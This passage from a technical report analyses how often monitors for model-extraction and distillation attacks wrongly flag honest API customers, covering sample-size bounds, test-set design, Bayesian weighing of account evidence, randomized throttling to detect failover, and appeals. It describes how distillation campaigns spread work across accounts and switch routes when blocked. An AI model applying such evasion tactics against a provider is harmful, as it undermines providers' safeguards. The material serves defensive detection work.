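Corll considers the proxy detector specific enough for production use at a false-positive rate of 1.20%, citing its precision of 81.5%. It wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations and correctly flagged 534 of 588 attacks. But that precision depends on attacks making up 5.5% of the test set. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 7%, and at one in 10,000 it would be below 1%. The false positives came from conversations such as role-play and creative writing,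 so a company that runs a role-playing app could see far more than 1.20% of its users' conversations blocked.

No provider appears to have published a false-positive rate for its extraction detectors along with the unit and test traffic needed to interpret it. Anthropic's claimed rate of below 0.1% comes closest. If that is per account per month, the provider in the example would wrongly flag up to 999 customers each month. If it is per request, every honest firm that sends 10,000 requests a month could expect up to ten wrong flags each month.

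## Measuring the false-positive rate before deployment

A provider has to check that its monitor stays within its false-positive limit before acting on any alarms. Confirming a low rate requires more legitimate traffic than most published tests have used, including traffic from the customers the monitor is most likely to flag.

### How many honest accounts a claim needs

Suppose the monitor judges *n* honest accounts and flags none. If its true FPR is *p* per account and the accounts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

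$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

To support a claim that a detector's false-positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the provider needs to test it on about 30,000 honest accounts without a false alarm. If the true rate were higher, a test of that size would produce at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. A claim of 1 in 100,000, the illustrative limit for suspensions, takes about 300,000 accounts. Each false alarm raises the number required.

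| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound | Accounts needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

To reliably pass a test that allows no false alarms, a monitor needs a false-positive rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, it will raise three false alarms on average in 30,000 accounts and has only a 5% chance of raising none. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 74%.

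The same sample gives a much less precise estimate for a small group of customers. If specialists make up 1% of accounts, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them. If the detector raised no false alarms in the whole sample, we could conclude that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only that the specialists' rate is below 1%.

### Counting independent observations

The 3/*n* rule fails when the observations are related. In the weeks Khilar used for development, the hollowed-selection detector raised no false alarms in 960 honest windows, so the rule puts its false-positive rate below about 0.3%. But the windows were 40 samples from each of 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share deadlines, fashions and bulk users.

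A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If *N* windows come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two windows in the same group, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent windows.

| Correlation within a week | Equivalent independent windows | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 0.3% |
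| 0.1 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 24 | 12% |

A test with no false alarms gives no information about *r*, because there are no alarms to cluster. Khilar therefore treats the week as the independent unit and puts the bound at about 12%. On the 17 later weeks, the same detector's false-alarm rate was 1.9%, which is six times the bound for independent windows but well below the 12% bound.

Tests of single accounts have the same problem. A thousand windows from one medical coding firm are data on only one customer. Forty such firms may provide little more evidence than one if they all use the same billing software, which prepends the same instructions to every note.

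Liu and colleagues report a 0.3% false-positive rate for their MMD detector, based on 2,100 honest windows, but the queries in those windows come from only eight datasets. If each dataset stands for one customer, up to 31% of customers in general might regularly set off alarms even if none of the eight had.

### The honest users in published tests

Researchers simulated honest users for their image detectors with public datasets. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 clients for PRADA, their detector based on the distances between queries. Each client sent 6,000 images. Twenty clients picked theirs at random from one of four collections of digits or traffic signs, and the other ten sent random noise.

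The researchers divided each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted a chunk as a false positive if it contained an alarm. The rate per chunk is lower than a client's chance of getting at least one false alarm. With a rate of 0.1%, one of those reported for traffic signs, a client with 120 independent chunks would have an 11% chance. The 0.1% also excludes the self-driving car, the only simulated client modelled on a particular use.

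*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector of the same name on far more users. The detector measures how hard each picture is for the protected classifier. The provider keeps copies of the classifier from 5 or 11 points in its training, and a picture is easy if its label stops changing at an early copy and hard if it stops changing at a late one. The detector then compares the mix of easy and hard pictures in a user's traffic with the mix in ordinary test pictures.

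The researchers set HODA's threshold on 40% of a test set and simulated 10,000 honest users by drawing their queries at random from the other 60%. HODA flagged one or two of these users. One of the test sets, CIFAR-10, contains 10,000 photographs, so all the users drew on the same 6,000. With 100 photographs per user, each photograph appeared in the traffic of about 167 users. The 10,000 users are therefore repeated samples of one average customer, and none of them specializes in a narrow domain.

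One simulated attack suggests how often HODA would flag an honest specialist. The attackers queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different subjects. The version of HODA with 11 copies had caught every attacker after 100 photographs. An honest customer who sent the same photographs would get the same score, so HODA would flag him just as often.

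*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) came closer to including a specialist among its honest users. Its detector, VarDetect, compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and computes the MMD between a user's last 100 pictures and the classifier's training pictures. Some honest users sent ordinary test pictures, while others sent related pictures of kinds the classifier had not learned, such as other traffic signs.

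At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect flagged the second kind of honest user on two of the three datasets. At 0.5, it flagged neither kind on any dataset and still caught the three main types of attack. But Pal and colleagues used 0.25 to test how well automatic blocking protects the classifier, and the only honest users in that test sent ordinary pictures. They report only whether each simulated user was flagged, which is too little data to estimate a false-positive rate.

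Both studies also assume that a provider can attribute each account's queries to one user. Pal and colleagues consider shared accounts, but only when at least one user is an attacker. None of the tests of PRADA, HODA or VarDetect included honest accounts that mixed several businesses, sent far more queries than the others or ran benchmarks. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT's low published false-positive rate comes from 13 sets of image queries. Such sets can test a detector on different kinds of picture, but not on a company's text templates or a product launch.

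Khilar's honest traffic is the most realistic because it consists of real conversations and keeps each user's week together, but it leaves out accounts with fewer than ten queries in a week. Khilar tested benchmark teams separately but reports the false-alarm rate per week, so the study doesn't show how often specialists or heavy users caused the false alarms.

### A test set built from account histories

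A provider can measure the false-positive rate better than any of these studies because it has its customers' records. It should test the detector on real accounts, keeping each account's queries together, in order and with their timestamps. It can then measure a separate rate for each group of customers likely to be wrongly flagged.

| Group | Accounts to include | What the group's rate would reveal |
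|---|---|---|
| Single-domain | Firms with one narrow use, including firms in rare fields | Whether the reference traffic suits specialists |
| Mixed-domain | Agencies, software platforms, resellers and universities | Whether several ordinary clients look suspicious together |
| Heavy | The busiest accounts, with every window they sent | How false alarms add up under repeated testing |
| Templated | Products that send fixed instructions with each request | Whether shared wording raises the score |
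| Evaluation | Teams that benchmark models from one or several accounts | Whether the monitor mistakes testing for extraction |
| Newly changed | Accounts just before and after a launch, a new client or a rewritten prompt | How long a legitimate change causes alarms |

An account can belong to several groups. The provider should assign accounts to groups before running the detector, using contracts, billing records and known product launches. Grouping accounts by their embeddings would be circular, as would choosing a customer's peers that way.

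All accounts of one company should go into either the reference traffic or the test traffic, not both. Otherwise the retailer with eight accounts would be compared partly with itself. The test traffic should also come from later months than the reference traffic, because a deployed monitor always compares new traffic with old.

Each group should have its own counts of honest accounts, false alarms and independent customers, along with false-alarm rates in the relevant units. For a heavy user, the rate per window measures the detector's performance, and the rate per account per month measures the customer's risk. For a detector that scores groups of accounts, the relevant measures are the share of weeks with a false alarm and the number of honest accounts on the resulting list.

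A useful test contains far more specialists than a random sample would, so its raw average is misleading. Suppose the monitor flags 60 of 3,000 specialists and 3 of 3,000 other customers. The raw rate is 1.05%. If specialists make up 1% of real customers, the overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 2\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.12\% .$$

Some groups will be too small to show that their false-positive rate is low. If a provider knows of only 40 benchmark teams, a test with no false alarms shows only that their rate is below about 7%. Staff can add cases by running public benchmarks from one, three and ten test accounts, much as Khilar did with a school mathematics test. These staged runs show whether a known pattern triggers alarms, but not how often real customers produce it.

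Whole histories also contain a lot of private text. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who monitors query traffic collect no more data than necessary and limit access and retention.

### Attackers hidden in past traffic

Some accounts in the history will belong to attackers whom nobody noticed. If the provider counts every account in the test as honest, it will record correct alarms as false ones. Let *c* be the share of hidden attackers and *f* the share of all accounts that the monitor flags. Then

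$$f = (1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR} + c\,\mathrm{TPR} .$$

The TPR on hidden attackers is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$\frac{f-c}{1-c} \le \mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{f}{1-c} .$$

If the monitor flags 0.15% of accounts and 0.1% are hidden attackers, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, depending on how many of the attackers it flags. Unlabelled traffic therefore can't confirm a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 when 1 in 1,000 accounts may be an attacker.

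If the provider deletes accounts before the test because their queries look suspicious, it also removes honest specialists and measures a false-positive rate that is too low. It can safely leave out accounts that it banned on other evidence, such as stolen payment cards. Keeping only long-standing customers with verified contracts would also bias the result, because new and small customers may trigger more alarms.

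A better method is to leave the accounts in and investigate those that the monitor flags, using evidence other than the query text. The provider doesn't have to label the rest, since a few undetected attackers among thousands of unflagged accounts barely change the number of honest ones. Suppose the monitor flags 30 of 20,000 accounts. Investigators confirm that 12 are attackers and 10 are honest, but can't classify the other 8. The provider should then report the measured FPR as a range from 0.05% to 0.09%, since it depends on how many of the 8 are honest.

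### A silent trial on live traffic

In a silent trial, the monitor scores live traffic and records its alarms, but the provider takes no action on them. Anthropic tested its weapons classifier this way. The trial exposes the monitor to customers and events that nobody thought to put in the test set. It also shows how many cases reviewers will receive and how often the monitor flags the same honest customer again.

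The trial should run the exact system the provider plans to deploy, because small changes can alter the FPR. In Khilar's later weeks, the volume scan's false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 6.2% with a different encoder, and to 11.3% with larger weekly populations. The MMD detector's rate varied less, from 0.3% to 1.7% of windows across five encoders.

A short trial can miss rare events even if it covers many accounts. If false alarms occurred in three of Khilar's 17 later weeks, a trial of four weeks picked at random from the 17 would have had a 42% chance of missing all three. A trial of 100,000 accounts in August gives a precise false-positive rate for that month but is a poor guide to the rate during exam season.

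A provider can't wait to establish a low false-positive rate for a detector that classifies a whole week's traffic at once. Showing that fewer than 1% of weeks contain a false alarm would take about 300 weeks without one, or nearly six years. The provider will have to start with a weaker claim, use alarms only to trigger human review, and keep counting false alarms after deployment.

The provider must keep the threshold fixed during the trial. If it adjusts the threshold after seeing the alarms, it has used the trial traffic to tune the monitor and needs later traffic to measure the false-positive rate fairly. The provider also can't use a silent trial to find attackers the monitor misses, because it investigates only the accounts the monitor flags.

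### Signs that a reported rate will not hold

Four features of a published test are reasons to expect a higher rate in use:

- The honest test data come from the same pool as the reference, as in the MMD detector's test. Even two random parts of one dataset can differ enough to matter. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set their threshold at the highest of 40,000 honest scores, so about 1 in 40,000 new honest users should exceed it. When they set VarDetect's threshold in the same way, it flagged 9 to 15 users in 10,000.
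- The test shuffles queries or accounts, which breaks up the honest clusters that cause false alarms.
- The designers chose the threshold on the test data. PRADA's threshold for digits produced no false alarms on the simulated clients, but the researchers had picked it by comparing thresholds on those same clients. Khilar's test on the untouched weeks avoids this problem.
- The headline figure is an accuracy at a 50% attack share. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives honest and attacking windows equal weight. By this measure, Mahalanobis distance scores 87.4%, although it flags 14.2% of honest windows. If one window in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

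## What to do when an account is flagged

When a text monitor flags a medical coding firm, the provider's staff know only that the firm's queries look unusual. In the example with a million accounts and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 8% of flagged accounts are extracting the model. That is too few to justify suspending every flagged account, but enough to investigate further. The provider can start with steps that an honest customer would barely notice and take stronger ones as the evidence grows.

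### From a log entry to an appeal

| Step | What the provider does | When to go further | Cost to an honest medical coding firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the alarm and keeps scoring the account | The alarm recurs, or the score is extreme | None that it notices |
| Gather account evidence | Checks payments, network addresses, devices and linked accounts | The evidence suggests extraction or settles nothing | Some loss of privacy |
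| Human review | Reads a sample of queries and looks up the firm's contract and product | The reviewer can't explain the traffic | An employee may read clinical notes |
| Ask the customer | Requests an explanation and proof of the business | The reply is missing or doesn't fit the traffic | A few hours' work |
| Limit | Caps the account's volume | Extraction has become very likely | Slower service or delayed growth |
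| Suspend | Blocks access | The customer appeals | The product stops working |
| Hear an appeal | Has a different employee re-examine the case | | Lost business until the decision |

The rule for weighing the costs of errors also applies to a single account. An action is worthwhile if the probability of extraction exceeds $C_w/(C_w + C_m)$, where $C_w$ is the cost of acting against an honest customer and $C_m$ is the cost of leaving an attacker alone. Suppose leaving an attacker alone costs $5,000. If questioning an honest customer costs $50, asking is worthwhile when the probability exceeds about 1%. If wrongly suspending a firm that serves hospitals costs $45,000, suspension is worthwhile only above 90%. An alarm with 8% precision therefore justifies asking the customer but not suspending the account.

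Questioning the account holder also warns an attacker, who may collect answers faster while the provider waits for a reply. The provider can prevent this by capping the account at its usual volume in the meantime. A firm with steady business would hardly notice the cap.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers may authorise distillation in some cases, such as adapting a model to the life sciences. The queries alone don't show whether a customer has permission, so a reviewer should check this before deciding whether the traffic looks like distillation.

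### How a second signal changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of extraction after the provider finds further evidence *E*. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of attackers for each honest account:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{attacker} \mid E]}{\Pr[\text{honest} \mid E]} = \frac{\Pr[\text{attacker}]}{\Pr[\text{honest}]} \times \frac{\Pr[E \mid \text{attacker}]}{\Pr[E \mid \text{honest}]} .$$

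All four probabilities on the right refer to accounts that the text monitor has already flagged. In the example, it flagged 900 attackers and 9,990 honest customers, so the odds that a flagged account is an attacker are 0.09. Suppose the provider then checks payment cards, and 50% of these attackers and 0.5% of these honest customers share a card with another account. A shared card is 100 times as likely for an attacker, so the odds for accounts that share one rise to 9, which is a probability of 90%. The counts give the same answer, with 450 attackers and about 50 honest customers sharing a card.

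The other 450 attackers don't share a card, and neither do about 9,940 honest accounts. The absence of a shared card therefore only lowers the probability that an account belongs to an attacker from 8% to 4%.

The same evidence is a weaker sign of extraction when the customer works in a rare specialism. In the earlier example where the monitor flagged 10% of specialists, only 0.9% of those flagged were attackers.

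| How many times likelier the evidence is for an attacker | Probability, starting from 8% | Probability, starting from 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 4% |
| 10 | 47% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

A reviewer who finds a shared payment card on the flagged account of a medical coding firm should consider extraction about as likely as not. The same finding on an average flagged account would make extraction nearly certain.

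### Honest customers who share cards, addresses and devices

The factor of 100 is valid only if the honest customers that the text monitor flags are no more likely to share a card than other honest customers. This is doubtful, because text monitors tend to flag classes, agencies and benchmark teams, which often pay for several accounts from one budget. If 0.5% of all honest customers share a card but 10% of the flagged ones do, a shared card is only five times as likely for an attacker as for a flagged honest customer. About 1,000 flagged honest accounts then share a card, and the probability that a flagged account with a shared card belongs to an attacker rises to 31% instead of 90%. A provider should measure the factor on flagged accounts that investigators have cleared, because a figure for all customers can be much too high.

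| Shared trait | Honest customers who may share it |
|---|---|
| Payment card | A retailer's national branches, an agency's client accounts, a research group |
| Network address | Students on a campus, staff in one office, strangers whose internet provider gives them the same address |
| Device or software details | Pupils using a school's computers, companies using the same code library |
| Timing | Teams whose tests run every night, students facing the same deadline |

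Several of these traits can have one cause. A class in a computer room shares an address, a type of device and a deadline, and its university may pay for all the accounts. If each trait were ten times as common among attackers as among legitimate users, multiplying the four factors would give a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The provider should instead treat the four traits as a single piece of evidence, because they add almost nothing once it knows that the accounts belong to one class.

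A stolen API key can also make an honest customer's account look hostile. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes intruders who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A reviewer can make the opposite mistake when a flagged account belongs to a transfer station, a grey-market service that resells access to American models. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, these services' users include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, and some services sell logs of users' conversations to model makers for distillation. The reviewer could read hundreds of ordinary questions on such an account and wrongly conclude that nobody was extracting the model.

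### How Anthropic attributed three campaigns

Anthropic says it attributed the three campaigns it reported in February 2026 using network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. None of this evidence depended on how similar the queries were.

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers through request metadata, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with infrastructure indicators and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. An honest medical coding firm is very unlikely to produce evidence like this, so such evidence can greatly raise a low estimated probability of extraction. Outsiders can't check the attributions because they rest on Anthropic's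 own records.

Linking an account to a rival's employee also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on Claude's answers, since the employee might use Claude for office work. Anthropic could close the accounts in these cases without that proof, because it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

A partner's report about a flagged account adds evidence only if the partner found something for itself. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Suppose it sends another provider a list of suspicious addresses, and that provider bans an account because its address is on the list. If Anthropic then treats the ban as confirmation, it is counting its own suspicion twice. To avoid this, providers should record where each indicator came from.

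In February, Anthropic also announced that it had built classifiers for distillation patterns, including attempts to make the model write out its reasoning, and was developing safeguards to make answers less useful for distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers. It had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes that attackers most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. This is a reason to expect a higher base rate of fraudulent accounts in these groups, but many of their honest applicants are also the customers with the least paperwork. A new medical coding firm, for example, may have no trading history or finished product to show.

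### What the American agencies recommend

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies acknowledge that companies also distil models legitimately. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists three immediate actions for American AI companies: detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly alter responses to suspected distillation; and share intelligence across organisations.

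SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies' detection advice includes comparing accounts' usage with their subscriptions. The agencies also recommend rate limits, access controls and output obfuscation. Like a benchmark team, an established medical coding firm that switches providers could be flagged by the rule against new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, because it brings all its customers on the first day.

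The agencies' advice on altered responses matters most to honest customers. They advise providers to reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, use a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style, without telling the account holder. The agencies argue that a distiller who knew about the change could work around it. They want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a provider can inform only the evaluators it recognises, and some benchmark teams hide their identity. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises the objection that a wrongly flagged customer has no way to know. The same objection applied to Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

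The three kinds of alteration differ in how much harm they do. A medical coding firm might not mind a change of style, unless its software expects a fixed format. Shallower reasoning could produce wrong billing codes, which the firm would pass on to hospitals.

Secrecy also makes a mistake last longer. Suppose degraded answers cost the firm $200 a day. If the provider announces the change, the firm complains and gets it reversed after two days, at a cost of $400. If the provider hides it until a review three months later, the cost is about $18,000. If a missed attacker still costs $5,000, the visible change is worthwhile when the probability that the account is an attacker exceeds 7%, and the hidden change only when it exceeds 78%. A visible change may also stop fewer attackers, which would raise its threshold somewhat. But on these figures, an unconfirmed text alarm would not justify secretly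 degrading answers.

When providers share intelligence, they can spread an error. If one provider wrongly lists the medical coding firm as a distiller and two others block it on that basis, the firm loses all its alternatives at once. SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. Customers would also need a way to have a wrong entry removed everywhere.

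### Measures that accuse nobody

A provider can reduce its dependence on alarms by asking all customers for some evidence or effort in advance. In a verified-customer programme, a company proves its identity and business once, and the provider considers this whenever the monitor flags the company's account. Suppose 95% of honest customers and 5% of attackers would pass the check. Passing lowers the probability of extraction for a flagged account from 8% to 0.5%. Failing raises it only to 63%, because about 500 of the 9,990 honest flagged accounts would fail too. These would include freelancers and very new firms, so the provider should ask further questions before suspending an account that fails.

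To be verified, a single-domain customer has to complete some paperwork and disclose who its clients are. Verification can't guarantee that every later query is legitimate, because someone may steal a verified firm's API key.

With a declared use case, the medical coding firm states that it will send clinical notes and receive billing codes, and the provider compares the firm's traffic with that description. The provider can then choose suitable reference traffic from the first day, before the account has any history. An attacker who wants to copy the model's medical coding ability can make the same declaration, so the provider still has to confirm that the product exists. But if an attacker declares medical coding and then collects programming answers, the traffic won't match the declaration. The firm has to update its declaration whenever it launches a product, and may have to reveal its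 plans to a company that could compete with it.

Proof of work makes suspicious use take more computing time. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) proposed making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The provider sets the puzzle's difficulty by estimating how much information the query reveals about the model. The estimate uses tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much outputs disclose about data. In their experiments with image classifiers, the method increased an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 times and a regular user's by up to two times. A provider of language models would need another way to measure the information in a free-text answer.

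A single-domain customer could face puzzles as hard as an attacker's if its unusual queries appear to reveal a great deal about the model. Suppose an answer normally takes two seconds and the hardest puzzle raises this to 200. At an assumed price of $0.05 for an hour on one processor core, a firm that sends 10,000 queries a day would pay about $28 a day. An overnight billing job could tolerate the delay, but a support bot that takes more than three minutes to reply is useless. A laboratory that wanted 16 million answers, as many as in the February campaigns, would pay about $44,000 and could solve the puzzles on many machines at once. A puzzle this hard might therefore ruin an honest interactive product while adding only a modest expense to a well-funded attack.

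### Throttling a group at random

Khilar proposes using enforcement to gather evidence. If a provider slows down some accounts in a campaign, the attacker may move their work to other accounts, and the provider can then look for this shift, called failover. The Next Web reports that the agencies describe operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

The provider first fixes a flagged group and a separate set of accounts to watch. It then divides the test period into 12 weeks and decides at random whether to throttle the flagged group in each. Excluding the schedules that throttle the group every week or never leaves 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules. For the schedule *Z* that it actually used, the provider computes *V*(*Z*), which measures how much more relevant traffic the watched accounts sent when the flagged group was throttled. Khilar compares both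 the same week and the following one, in case the work moves late. The provider then recalculates the score for every other schedule with the same traffic:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of schedules } Z' \text{ with } V(Z') \ge V(Z)}{4094} .$$

If throttling has no effect on the watched accounts, the real schedule is one of 4,094 equally likely ones, and *p* falls to 1% or below at most 1% of the time. A homework deadline or a holiday can't raise that rate, because the provider chose the throttled weeks at random. The test therefore avoids the threshold drift that affects other monitors.

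Khilar simulated the method with WildChat traffic and a campaign of 50 accounts. In 120 runs without a campaign, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level. When the flagged group held about half the attacking accounts, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work to other accounts. Campaigns that dropped the work went undetected but lost 40% of their output. In the largest population, the flagged group already contained all 50 attacking accounts, so the campaign had no other accounts to take over the work.

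Khilar also simulated an honest team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work and switched accounts when one slowed down. With half the team in the flagged group, the test raised an alarm in 82% to 98% of runs. The test measures whether accounts share work, and many legitimate businesses build in failover so that their products keep working during an outage.

The test is weaker evidence of extraction when more honest groups have failover. Suppose a flagged group has an 8% probability of extraction, and the test is positive for all extraction campaigns, 90% of honest groups with failover and 1% of other honest groups. A positive result raises the probability to 90% if no honest groups have failover, 83% if 1% do, and 48% if 10% do. A provider would have to measure this share among its own customers.

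The method also penalizes accounts before anyone has established guilt. Khilar estimates that each detection would throttle about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts. The test takes 12 weeks, and a medical coding firm in the flagged group would have slow service for about six of them.

A gentler variant does not slow the service. In a simplified simulation, Khilar added one of four equivalent follow-up suggestions, chosen at random, to each answer, then checked whether other accounts used them. When a campaign drew 10% of its later queries from suggestions shown to its other accounts, the test detected it within four weeks 62% of the time. The test never detected a campaign with fixed prompts, and an honest team that shared its answers was flagged exactly as often as the campaign that used suggestions.

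### Appeals and reversals

A wrongly suspended customer knows things the provider doesn't, so an appeal can bring in new evidence. A medical coding firm, for example, can demonstrate its software, name a hospital that uses it, or explain that it changed its prompts last week. The appeal should go to an employee who didn't suspend the account, and that employee should not decide by rereading the queries, since they look the same as before. The provider has to tell the customer which behaviour it objects to so that the customer can give a useful reply, but it can keep the exact threshold secret.

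Published totals of bans, appeals and reversals are of little use for estimating how often extraction monitors wrongly flag honest customers, because they cover all kinds of violation, including spam, fraud and attempts to produce dangerous material. No provider appears to publish separate figures for extraction. Individual complaints are also hard to interpret. The developer who feared losing custom models after a policy warning gave only one side of the case and described nothing related to extraction.

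Many wronged users never appeal. Some open another account, some move to a competitor, and some don't know that they can. If *R* is the number of correct reversals, *a* the share of wronged users who appeal, and *v* the share of their appeals that succeed, the number of wrongful bans is

$$W = \frac{R}{a\,v} .$$

Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts and reverses 200 of the bans after appeal. This 0.2% reversal rate can understate the error rate. If only 10% of wrongly banned users appeal and half of them succeed, 4,000 of the bans were wrongful, or 4%. The error rate for extraction bans is still unknown. If 1,000 of the bans were for extraction, anywhere from none to 200 of those could have been reversed.

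A provider can better estimate how many of its extraction suspensions are wrongful by re-examining a random sample of them, whether or not the customers appealed. If investigators check 300 and find no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of wrongful suspensions. The investigators would need enough evidence about each account to recognise a mistake, so this method doesn't work for cases that rest on query text alone.

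Reinstating a firm doesn't change its queries, so the same monitor may flag it again the following week. The provider should record why it cleared the firm and consult that explanation at the next alarm. The record needs an expiry date, and a sudden change in the account's addresses or system prompt should reopen the case, because otherwise someone using a stolen key could benefit from the firm's earlier clearance.
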